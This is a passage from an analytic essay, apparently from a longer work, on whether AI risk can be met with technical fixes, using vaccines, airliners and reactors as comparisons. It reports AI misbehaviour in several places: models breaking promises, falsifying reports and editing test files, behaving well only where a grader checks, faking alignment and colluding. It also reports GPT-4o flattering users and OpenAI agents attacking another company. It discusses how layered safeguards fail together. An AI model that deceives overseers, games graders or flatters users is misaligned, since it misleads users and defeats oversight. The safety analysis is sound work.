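No nuclear war has followed, but nobody can rerun the Cold War without the bomb to see how much it helped prevent war. People therefore can't judge this fix as they can judge a steering column, and the reason is unrelated to whether war has a social origin.

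### Three rules for a technological fix

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed a different way of deciding when to expect a technical fix to work. Their article in *Nature* compared vaccination, which has made great progress, with the teaching of reading, which has made little despite a great deal of research. They drew three rules from the comparison, which Hill lists in *Three rules for technological fixes*. In simpler words, they are:

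- **Cause and effect:** the technology itself must contain most of what connects the problem to its solution.
- **Agreed criteria:** people must be able to judge the effects by standards that few of them dispute.
- **An existing core:** research should improve a standard technique that people already use.

A vaccine prevents disease largely on its own. It works in nearly every child who receives it, even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call America's "notoriously dysfunctional health care system", according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. The success of a reading method depends much more on the teacher, the pupil and the school. A vaccine's results are also easier to judge, because anyone can count cases of measles, while researchers still disagree about which way of teaching reading is best. Vaccine makers have been improving the same basic technique for more than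 two centuries, but no method of teaching reading has stayed dominant for long.

None of the rules depends on where a problem came from. The causal link that matters is between the remedy and its result. For example, a vaccine works the same way whether a virus came from an animal or a laboratory. The rules also don't require a fix to address the problem's deepest cause. Hill reports that Sarewitz and Nelson applied them to climate change and favoured research on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy, which would prevent the emissions.

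That recommendation now looks mistaken, since solar power has become cheap and widespread while air capture still removes only a minute fraction of yearly emissions. Sarewitz and Nelson may have misapplied their own rules, because solar panels also had an established technical core. Either way, careful people can use the rules and still back the wrong technology.

*A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* (Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, 2016) concludes that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without an established theory or a standard technique to improve. The paper still considers the rules useful for screening out unpromising options, and suggests that experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule. Any formula for combining the scores should meet several conditions,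 including that a zero on any rule makes the total zero. Multiplying the scores and taking the lowest score both meet these conditions. With scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.081 and the lowest score is 0.1, so two high scores don't make up for a very low one. Because a strict screen of this kind would have rejected Volta's battery, it is better suited to deciding which technologies to rely on than which to study.

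### How alignment measures up

Alignment meets the rule about cause and effect better for some problems than for others. When a model has a particular bad habit, a developer can act directly on what produced it, as Rosu and Wang did when they changed how they rewarded their auditing model. Giving a model the aims its developers want is harder. *The Problem*, a 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares current training to teaching a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns which behaviour leads to which results, but it doesn't come to share your wish to stay alive. The late snapshot of o3 behaved similarly, breaking its promise far less often when it had learned that its grader rewarded honesty.

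Early vaccinators had no theory of immunity and relied on trial and error guided by folk wisdom, so alignment might also succeed without the deep understanding that Byrnes wants. But a vaccinator could treat one patient, wait, and learn from a failure that harmed only a few people. MIRI and Byrnes both argue that developers of a superintelligence would have to get alignment right the first time.

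A vaccine also protects a vaccinated child even if the neighbours refuse it, but one company's well-aligned model doesn't protect anyone from another company's badly aligned one. How far an alignment technique reduces the danger from AI as a whole therefore depends in large part on whether every developer uses it.

Alignment does worst on the requirement that success be judged by agreed criteria. Researchers can count some kinds of misbehaviour without much dispute, such as broken promises, falsified reports and edited test files. They can then check whether a new method reduces the count, and a reduction is real progress for systems already in use. But a low count doesn't show how a model would act with more power and no grader. MIRI says that watching a candidate for high office play a board game wouldn't show whether the candidate would abuse power. Großmann doubts that anyone can list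 the possible catastrophes in advance.

Vaccination has a mild form of the same difficulty. Pielke notes that the United States went from almost 58,000 polio cases in 1953 to none in 2000, so younger people have never seen what the vaccine prevents. They can look up the earlier figures, but nobody has figures for how superintelligent systems behave before and after alignment. Expert opinion is a poor substitute. MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if there is no aggressive policy response. They also quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has called 10% within 20 years a reasonable figure for governments but has put his own estimate above 50%.

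Alignment meets the rule about an existing core better than it once did. About a year into the Covid pandemic, Pielke wrote that people had no experience with technologies like AI. Developers now have a great deal of experience with them. They train leading models with broadly similar methods, so they can test an improvement on one model and often carry it over to the next.

It is uncertain whether this core will still work on much more capable systems. MIRI quotes OpenAI's 2023 statement that its alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", because they rely on people supervising the system. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is more hopeful. He thinks developers may be able to use each generation of AI to make the next one safer, and sees no clear reason to expect a sharp break between systems weak enough to study and systems strong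 enough to kill everyone. The core can improve along with capability if capability rises gradually, but experience with weaker systems may be of little use if it jumps.

For the misbehaviour of current models, alignment passes all three rules well enough that developers should expect steady progress. For superintelligence, it comes close to failing the rule on agreed criteria, and its strengths on the other rules don't make up for that. Sarewitz says people should describe research of this kind as a search for fundamental knowledge that may succeed only in the long run and has "a significant chance of failure". He does not conclude that they should abandon it. Society can fund such research, but it would be unwise to make its own safety depend on quick success.

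### A technical diagnosis and a political remedy

MIRI, which has worked on alignment for two decades, reaches much the same conclusion in stronger terms. It argues that the danger has a technical cause, because developers cannot reliably give a trained system particular goals or check which goals it has. In its account, a capable system with the wrong goals would treat people as obstacles or use up the resources they need to live, even if companies were not greedy and states were not hostile.

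MIRI proposes a political remedy in which governments stop progress toward superintelligence worldwide until researchers know how to align it, which MIRI thinks could take several generations. It argues that American rules copied by a few allies would not be enough, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. As a first step, it wants governments to create an "off switch" for advanced AI development by identifying the developers, tracking the specialised computer hardware, confining the work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settling in advance who can order a shutdown and how. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI make a similar proposal, which Kraus describes as a treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and end any research that could produce superintelligence.

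MIRI also would not simply fund a crash programme of alignment research, because it doubts that the people in charge could tell a sound proposal from a fatal one when so many researchers have reasons to oversell their own. It calls this "an organizational and bureaucratic problem, and not just a technical one". Any institution that tries to manage alignment research therefore also faces the field's difficulty in agreeing on criteria.

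MIRI's position accepts the exemption argument's second premise, that the hazard lies in how trained systems behave, but doesn't rely on a technical remedy. It also doesn't fit the complaint by Kroll and colleagues that people who worry about future AI have settled on a narrow set of technical solutions. MIRI wants a political agreement to provide time for technology, the reverse of Weinberg's hope that technology would provide time for social change.

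The case for a halt depends on the diagnosis, and Kraus disputes several parts of it. MIRI argues that training will produce goals its designers didn't intend, just as evolution shaped people to have children but left them with a taste for junk food. Kraus replies that no engineer oversaw evolution, whereas developers can pause training, test a model and change course. He adds that a misaligned system might still fail to take over if other AI systems monitored it and laboratories had better security. If he is right, measures less drastic than a halt could be enough. He and MIRI agree that the danger comes from a machine, but they disagree about how hard alignment is and how much a misaligned system could do.

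A halt also has to be practical. Governments could agree to end CFC production partly because they expected substitutes and could measure the chemicals in the air. Inspectors could count the specialised chips that advanced AI depends on, but they could not detect a better training method the way they detect CFCs. Existing AI systems could provide some of what companies hope to get from superintelligence, but hardly all of it. MIRI admits that a halt is "a large ask". Governments may accept the off switch more readily, because they could also use it in smaller emergencies, such as when AI systems spread large amounts of false information during an epidemic.

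### Whether origin is still evidence

One could object that a problem's origin is a clue to its remedy, even if it doesn't settle the matter. The maker of a machine can change it. A few car companies could redesign the steering column for everyone, but poverty has no manufacturer who could redesign it. Someone who knew only that a danger came from a manufactured product would be sensible to look at the product first.

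A problem's origin can be a clue to its remedy, but mainly because it suggests how many people must act and how often, which can be checked directly. Weinberg used this test. Safer steering columns and seat belts both addressed deaths in cars. The columns required decisions from only a few manufacturers, but the belts required one from every occupant on every trip, and only the belts needed a law to bring them into general use. Once people know how many decisions a remedy needs, knowing that the danger came from a car adds little.

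On this test, AI is a mixed case. Few companies can train the most capable models, so a better training method can reach most users if those companies adopt it. But, as Nielsen pointed out, people can cheaply retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. Preventing that danger depends on many people behaving well, more like drivers than car companies.

A hazard that comes from a machine also has more than one kind of possible remedy. When people create a danger by building something, they can build it differently or not build it, and not building it takes laws and inspectors more than engineers. Governments could decide that factories would stop making CFCs, whereas nobody can decide that measles will not exist. Anyone who cites the machine origin of AI risk in favour of alignment also has to accept it as evidence for the halt MIRI proposes.

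## How airliners and reactors became safer, and how far

The exemption argument relies on aircraft and reactors as dangerous machines that engineers made safe. For airliners the record is remarkable. Commercial planes had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown, according to a *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls* by John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol. At that rate, today's airlines would have more than 7,000 a year. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists three in 2025 for the large jets it covers. (The list omits the Air India crash of June 2025, because officials still classed its cause as unknown.)

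The safety record for reactors is harder to interpret. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) recalls a manager in Chinese infrastructure and thinks he was wrong to be confident that the practices behind safe air travel would also work for nuclear power, because aviation's success depends on conditions that reactors don't meet. If Downer is right, anyone who compares AI with both airliners and reactors has to say which it resembles.

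### A target nobody can test

The makers of an airliner have to show that it is safe before it carries passengers. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires each safety-critical system to run for more than a billion flight-hours, on average, before it fails. Testing a single copy for a billion hours would take over 114,000 years, and testing a thousand copies at once would still take 114 years. Even then, a system only half as reliable as required would have about a 14% chance of getting through the test without a failure.

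Engineers close the gap with redundancy, fitting more than one part that can do the same job. Suppose a safeguard fails on one flight in 10,000, a rate that tests can confirm. A plane with two is in danger only when both fail on the same flight, and multiplying the two probabilities gives one flight in 100 million. With enough spare parts, engineers can calculate failure rates far too low for any laboratory to observe. Downer writes that regulators justify their confidence in reactors in essentially the same way.

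### Safeguards that fail together

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Sometimes several fail for one shared reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so a plane that hits one bird with its left engine is more likely than usual to hit another with its right. Software can also cause such failures. If two flight computers run the same program, one programming error can disable both. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method for the Analysis*, trace such failures to a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that links the components.

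The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which has many variants, as Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat show in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models in the Quantification of Common Cause*. It assumes that a fixed share of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all of them. For two safeguards,

chance that both fail ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

where p is the chance that one safeguard fails and β is the share of its failures with a common cause. Take p as one in 10,000 and β as 5%. Shared causes then contribute 0.000005, and coincidences only about 0.000000009. Both safeguards fail about once in 200,000 flights, 500 times as often as the multiplication suggested. A third safeguard would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it as well. To get within a factor of two of the original figure, engineers would have to keep shared causes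 down to 0.01% of failures and know that they had done so. They would be trying to measure an event about as rare as the one they wanted to rule out.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling common cause failures to an American reactor safety study of 1975. But people can't tell from a formula which causes two safeguards share, and they can overlook one.

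The tests that supply the starting figures are also open to dispute. To find out whether an engine can survive a bird strike, the FAA has testers run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still argue about what kinds of bird to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. Such doubts hardly matter in most engineering, but they matter for a claim of one failure in a billion hours because it leaves almost no room for error.

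By this reasoning, nobody should be able to build an extremely reliable new airliner, or predict that it will be one. Yet airlines fly thousands of nearly identical planes for decades, and the planes' records have generally matched the predictions. Downer calls this the aviation paradox. He cites a 1998 calculation that someone who took a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to have a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash.

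### Learning from crashes

Downer's explanation is that regulators rely on how earlier aircraft performed, not on the tests and the multiplication, whatever their paperwork suggests. They check that the changes in a new model won't make it worse, then expect it to do about as well. Armies judge the reliability of rifles similarly, by counting how often they have jammed.

This works because airliners have an enormous service history, manufacturers keep designs stable so that the history of one model is relevant to the next, and the industry investigates failures thoroughly. Computerised controls and composite materials were expected to save weight and fuel, for instance, but manufacturers waited until air forces had used them for decades before putting them into airliners. Investigators sometimes search the ocean floor for years to find out why a plane crashed. After two Comet airliners were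 lost in the early 1950s, they found that stress had built up at the corners of the rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests had failed to reveal, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes a later surprise, the failure of a safety feature in the Boeing 737. Boeing had divided the plane's skin into panels about ten inches square, with straps between them to stop a tear from spreading. If the skin ruptured, a single panel was supposed to flap open and let the air out gently. In 1988 an eighteen-foot length of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 at 24,000 feet, killing a flight attendant. The panels had all been exposed to the same salt air. Salt water had crept between the layers of metal, and corrosion and fatigue had weakened so much of the skin that the straps couldn't contain the tear.

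Downer calls this an epistemic accident, which results from a reasonable belief that turns out to be false. Unlike Charles Perrow's normal accidents, from which engineers learn little, epistemic accidents are likely to recur until someone corrects the belief behind them, so they are worth investigating. Downer expects them to be more common in new kinds of machines.

Aircraft manufacturers explain their success differently. Airbus' *Hull Losses* attributes the long fall in accidents to both the new technology in each generation of aircraft and continuous small improvements. The two accounts are compatible if the new technology arrives slowly enough for people to learn from it. Boeing's figures show that the learning has continued, with a fatal accident rate 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the decade before.

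### What Concorde's record can show

Concorde is Downer's example of an airliner that broke with the standard design. It flew at twice the speed of sound, which required new wings, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that tilted so the pilots could see the runway. Only fourteen entered service. In 27 years it had one fatal accident, in July 2000, when an Air France Concorde crashed after taking off from Paris, but it made far fewer flights than ordinary airliners. Downer puts the total at about 50,000, against 232 million for the Boeing 737 over the same period, and concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners.

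Both of Downer's figures seem to be wrong. British Airways' *Celebrating Concorde* gives just under 50,000 Concorde flights for that airline alone, and Air France flew Concordes too. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2004) gives Concorde a rate of 11.36 losses per million departures, and since it had one loss, that means about 88,000 flights. The same document implies somewhat over 100 million flights for all models of the 737. Downer's figure for the 737 would be more than half of the roughly 430 million flights that Boeing counts for all large Western jets since 1959.

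The evidence supports a weaker form of his conclusion. Concorde was probably less safe than the best airliners of its time, but its record can't establish that it was less safe than the average jet. On Boeing's figures, its accident rate was about seven times the average for all jets and 31 times that of the 737 models introduced in the 1980s. But a rate based on one accident is very uncertain. An aircraft as safe as the average jet would have had about a 14% chance of at least one loss in 88,000 flights, and one as safe as those 737s would have had about a 3% chance.

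The stronger evidence is that Concorde's operators could learn only slowly, because the aircraft flew so little. According to The Independent, each British Airways Concorde flew an average of 2.33 hours a day, compared with 12.7 for one of the airline's Boeing 777s. There were some warnings, though. Himal Southasian's *The Concorde and the Nuclear Reactor* notes that tyres burst during take-off on four occasions between 1979 and 1981. The Paris crash also began with a burst tyre, which threw debris against a fuel tank. Engineers lined the tanks with Kevlar only after that crash.

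### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on an old design's record after changing something important. Under pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, Boeing put larger engines on the 737. The engines changed how the plane handled in some steep climbs, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down to correct this. The FAA approved the first MAX model in March 2017 by amending the 737's existing certificate. It was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

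MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings activated it repeatedly until the pilots lost control, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Errors in multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant sensors did not cause these crashes, because MCAS did not use a second sensor as a backup.

Congressional investigators found that commercial pressure had shaped the software and that regulators had failed to catch the problem. Roll Call's *House committee* (2020) reports that managers put up "countdown clocks" to remind staff of deadlines. The MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor. Boeing also maintained that pilots didn't need much extra training. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA had let Boeing employees act on its behalf and that some of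 them didn't tell it about possible safety problems. FAA managers also overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. Of the five main factors in JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), only one, faulty design and performance assumptions, is mainly technical. The others are production pressure, concealment, conflicts of interest and Boeing's influence over its regulator.

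In January 2021 Boeing admitted to prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. The admission gives some support to the committee's report, which readers might otherwise distrust because Democratic staff wrote it and may have favoured explanations that call for stricter regulation. The remedy was partly technical. Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors and act only once each time they signal danger, and the FAA required pilots to train for it in a simulator. Congress also tightened the law on certification.

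The case exposes a weakness in how aviation stays safe. Small changes to a proven design deserve less scrutiny than new designs do, but somebody has to judge which changes are small, and the manufacturer saves money when more of them qualify. Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that no rule can perfectly define a small change, so safety depends heavily on the company's culture. He wrote after a panel blew out of a MAX in January 2024, apparently because someone had failed to fit the bolts. He found such an ordinary cause ominous because most failures of modern airliners are subtle.

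A defender of alignment can fairly say that MCAS was bad engineering and that good engineering fixed it, but a critic can answer that Boeing's engineers already knew how to use two sensors. The case is much better evidence about why companies neglect known safeguards than about how to discover new ones, and alignment researchers are mostly trying to discover new ones.

### Three reactor accidents

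Reactors lack most of what makes aviation's method work. About 400 were operating in 2011. If all of them had run for sixty years without an accident, they would have accumulated about 210 million hours, well short of a billion. Their designs also differ far more than those of airliners, and builders adapt each plant to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that one could infer little from those designs about reactors elsewhere. Downer points out that if other reactors' accidents are irrelevant, so are their years without accidents. He cites estimates of one serious meltdown for every 1,300 to 3,600 years of reactor operation, a far higher rate than official assessments had predicted.

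In March 1979, a fault at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania cut off the normal flow of cooling water, and a relief valve opened and then failed to close. A light in the control room wrongly indicated that it had closed. According to Downer's summary of Perrow's account, backup valves were also shut, and a tag hid the light that would have shown this. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which found that the operators had misread the plant's condition and cut back the emergency cooling. It concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

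The commission criticised the operators' training and instructions, the control room, the companies involved and the regulator, without suggesting that the operators were careless. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and operators there had also cut back the water. Thirteen months before the Pennsylvania accident, an engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send out clear instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. The industry had the information and failed to use it. Downer thinks aviation is good at using such information. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and very little radiation reached the public.

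The official explanation of the Chernobyl explosion shifted from operator error toward reactor design. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, first put most of the blame on the operators for breaking rules during a test. It relied on the account that Soviet experts gave in Vienna in August 1986, four months after the explosion. In 1992 INSAG published a revised report that gave much more weight to the design. Steam bubbles in the cooling water sped up the reaction, so overheating could cause further overheating. The control rods, meant to stop the reaction, had graphite sections that could briefly increase it as the rods went in. Engineers had seen this effect at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, but designers had not corrected it. Some of the rules that the operators were accused of breaking also turned out not to exist.

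The Soviet delegation had an obvious reason to prefer the first explanation, since other reactors of the same design were still running. The revised report pointed to a technical cause, but it also blamed a poor safety culture throughout the organisations that designed, ran and regulated the reactors. The most direct remedies were physical. Engineers changed the fuel and control rods in the remaining reactors and made their shutdown systems faster.

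Fukushima is the clearest nuclear case of common-cause failure. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and emergency generators started as planned. Then a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded nearly all of them, along with switchboards and batteries, and three reactors melted down. The plant's defences were designed for a wave of about 6 metres. Having several generators gave little protection because most of them were in basements on the same shore.

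An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" in 2012. It found that the operating company and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami could black out the plant, and that the regulator had been too close to the company to insist on changes. The commission's chairman also blamed habits of deference in Japanese culture. Critics objected that such a broad explanation leaves nobody responsible. The Onagawa plant, which was nearer the centre of the earthquake, shut down safely, largely because its builders had put it on higher ground.

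These findings don't show how much of nuclear risk is technical. Nancy Leveson's warning that investigators choose where to stop looking for causes applies to all of them. A parliamentary commission, for example, has more reason to examine the regulator than a valve. But apart from INSAG's first, none of the inquiries supports attributing a reactor accident only to the machine or only to the people around it.

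It is also hard to say how much safer reactors have become. After Three Mile Island, American utilities founded an institute to inspect one another's plants and share lessons, and no commercial reactor in the United States has melted down in the about 4,500 reactor-years since. If the average rate were one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, the chance of no meltdowns over that period would be more than one in five. The improvement may well be large, but the record is too short to prove it.

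### Reactors that depend less on people

Alvin Weinberg drew a different lesson from Three Mile Island. He had earlier wanted a permanent corps of professionals to watch over nuclear power. In 1984 he and Irving Spiewak proposed, in *Science*, that a second nuclear era might need "inherently safe" reactors, whose safety would depend on physics and chemistry instead of people, pumps and valves.

One of their two examples was a Swedish design called PIUS. Its core sat at the bottom of a large pool of water containing boron, which stops the reaction. Running pumps kept the pool water out of the core. If the pumps stopped, the water would flow in by itself, shut the reactor down and cool it for about a week. The other was a small gas-cooled reactor that released so little heat after shutdown, relative to its size, that the heat could escape through the walls before it damaged the fuel.

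Tests have shown that such designs can work. In April 1986, three weeks before Chernobyl, American engineers blocked the automatic shutdown of an experimental reactor in Idaho and switched off its main cooling pumps while it was running at full power. The fuel and coolant grew hotter, which slowed the reaction, and the reactor stabilized without damage. In 2023 Chinese engineers cut off the cooling of a gas-cooled reactor like the one Weinberg and Spiewak had described, and it cooled by itself. Other modern reactors use a more limited form of passive safety, in which gravity and natural circulation supply cooling water for about three days without pumps or operators.

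This is the strongest example in nuclear power for the exemption argument. The reactor's design replaces constant human vigilance, and Weinberg had once preferred the intrauterine device to the daily pill for a similar reason. The design also avoids part of Downer's objection, because engineers can test the main claim directly by turning off the cooling, without having to multiply probabilities.

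But passive equipment can still depend on people. One of the Fukushima reactors had a cooling system that needed no pumps, but its valves were closed when the power failed, and for hours staff wrongly believed it was working. New designs also behave in unexpected ways. Measurements at an early German gas-cooled reactor showed that parts of the core were at least 200 degrees Celsius hotter than engineers had calculated. Safer designs also need buyers. Nobody built PIUS, and utilities mostly stayed with the kinds of reactor they knew. They had a respectable reason, since only a familiar design has a service history. Downer's argument for stable designs therefore conflicts with Weinberg's case for safer new ones. Weinberg's case seems stronger for reactors, because their service history is limited anyway.

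### What carries over to AI

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak uses aviation to argue that AI will not become safe by itself. Only about one flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, but even though everyone wants planes to land safely, it took fifty years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by a factor of about a hundred. That is a fall of about 9% a year, and five years at that pace would remove only 37% of the risk. Barak thinks AI may make the equivalent of the progress from bicycles to spaceships in a decade. Success is also harder to measure for AI than for a plane, which either lands safely or doesn't, because a general AI system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

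Some of aviation's advantages carry over to AI. A widely used AI model accumulates service experience much faster than any reactor, and its developer can correct every copy at once. Barak expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, a kind of design stability that should keep lessons from today's models useful, although this expectation fits awkwardly with his analogy of bicycles and spaceships. For everyday errors, such as false answers or broken code, AI looks much like aviation.

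For catastrophic failures, AI looks more like nuclear power than aviation. Such failures would be rare, little past experience would apply to them, and society could not withstand many of them in order to learn from them. AI also adds a difficulty that neither aviation nor nuclear power has faced. A model may behave well only where a grader can check it, so years of good service would be weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a wing.

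Steven Byrnes wanted AI developers to understand their systems well enough to predict how they would behave outside test conditions. According to Downer, even aviation did not become this safe through such understanding alone, because engineers learned only part of what they needed from models and tests and had to learn the rest from crashes. Byrnes's demand therefore looks stricter than existing practice. Downer's account also strengthens Byrnes's worry, because a society can learn from accidents only if it survives them.

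Many AI companies now plan to use several imperfect safeguards together. Dung and Mai show that the protection this gives depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If they always failed together, the chance would still be 10%, and a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate would be safer than all ten. The beta-factor model covers the cases in between. For example, if 5% of each safeguard's failures came from a cause common to all ten, they would all fail together about once in 200 times.

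Dung and Mai then ask which weaknesses seven alignment techniques share. They consider seven conditions that could defeat a technique:

- Developers may be unwilling to pay for it in money or performance.
- AI abilities may become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model may learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems may collude.
- Training on a narrow bad habit may make a model misbehave broadly.
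- Judging an answer may be little easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they like | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers by written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 0 |
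| Debate | Two models argue in front of a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal patterns for ideas such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into easier ones for AI helpers and train stronger systems on the results | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |

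The top three techniques are the easiest to use with current training methods, but five of the conditions could defeat all three. Like three generators in one basement, they could fail together. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, the failure of good behaviour to carry over, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. They based their counts on reasoning rather than experiments and call them exploratory. They leave out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which may fail for different reasons and so may add more protection than another training method would.

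Scientist AI resembles Weinberg's inherently safe reactor because it is meant to remove the source of danger instead of adding a guard. Like PIUS, it may never be built. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be much less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future, so a company that built them would fall behind its rivals. They suggest developing them through publicly funded projects and using political action to make developers more willing to accept the disadvantage. Their analysis implies that even getting technical safeguards that fail for different reasons is partly a political problem.

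AI governance could also borrow from nuclear regulation. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds those on domestic safety rules fairly optimistic. Some recommend that developers prove in advance that certain risks are below set limits, as modern nuclear regulators require. Downer's argument is a reason for caution. If engineers can't reliably calculate the chance of a meltdown, an AI developer is unlikely to do better with a system whose behaviour comes from training, and a precise figure could give false comfort. A regulator could still ask for such a proof to examine its assumptions, as long as it also planned for the proof to be wrong. Downer wants regulators to plan for the same kind of error with reactors, where he thinks faith in the calculations has led governments to neglect evacuation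 plans and to allow several reactors on one site.

Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show what will not work. She sees considerable differences, since AI is software, private companies dominate it, it changes quickly, and people disagree about its risks far more than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Incident reporting, which helped both aviation and nuclear power, is the proposal that depends least on the technologies being similar. One of the works she reviews recommends that AI developers decide beforehand which events they must report. The unsent warning before Three Mile Island supports this recommendation, because a company that decides afterwards can find reasons to treat a near-miss as routine.

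## What failures of AI systems show about their causes

When an AI system misbehaves, researchers have a better chance than most accident investigators of finding out how the machine and the organisation around it each contributed. They can copy a model exactly and run the copies under different arrangements, so they can sometimes compare the results directly. Investigators of Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX had to imagine the comparison, because nobody could rerun the accident with better-trained operators or repeat the plane's certification at a company without countdown clocks.

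### How to separate the causes

Researchers can keep the model the same and change its surroundings, such as its instructions, supervision or the other agents it works with. If the behaviour changes, the model alone can't explain it. They can also keep the surroundings the same and change the training, as Højmark and colleagues did by giving the same tasks to snapshots from different stages of o3's training.

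*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the agents' surroundings, in this case which other agents they worked with. Groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete, and each agent chose where to send its request. Every prompt contained a number. In 24 groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in another 24 they saw different ones, but the full set of prompts was identical in both conditions. With one of the models, agents chose the option labelled A almost equally often in both conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. Yet nine of the groups with different numbers finished all eight jobs, and none of the groups with a common number did.

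Experiments like this can show that a cause matters, but they often can't say what share of the blame it deserves. Suppose an agent strays outside its task in 20% of runs, and that safeguards and better training would each cut the rate a hundredfold:

| | No safeguards | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly trained model | 20% | 0.2% |
| Well-trained model | 0.2% | 0.002% |

Either safeguards or better training alone would remove 99% of the problem. Those shares add up to 198%, so people can't sensibly say what percentage of the misbehaviour was the model's fault. They can still ask which changes would have prevented it and what each would have cost.

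A model's surroundings are also partly technical. A program that monitors an AI agent, for example, is a piece of engineering outside the model, though people decide whether to switch it on.

After a real incident, investigators can seldom run the whole experiment, so they have to ask of each event whether the harm would have happened without it. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI behaviour, wants such investigations to establish which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards running. Großmann warns that investigators need to judge a system by a standard set beforehand, because an aligned system can do harm by accident and people can call almost any harm unintended once it has happened. Such a standard existed in two well-documented failures at OpenAI: the release of an over-flattering chatbot in 2025 and an attack by the company's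 own agents on another company in 2026.

### The flattering chatbot

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, all of which OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

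During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures and gives each measure a weight. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main measure, which had been limiting flattery.

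A hypothetical calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 0.2 points on the main measure but loses by 0.4 points on users' ratings. If users' ratings have a share w of the total weight, the honest answer leads by

0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w

One change that raised w to 20% would leave the honest answer 0.08 points ahead, so engineers who tested that change alone would see nothing wrong. Two such changes would raise w to 40% and put the flattering answer 0.04 points ahead, so training would push the model toward flattery.

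The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked flattery, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers who talked with the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

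| What happened | Kind of cause | Why someone might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings became part of the reward | Technical | Rewarding what users like is also a product decision |
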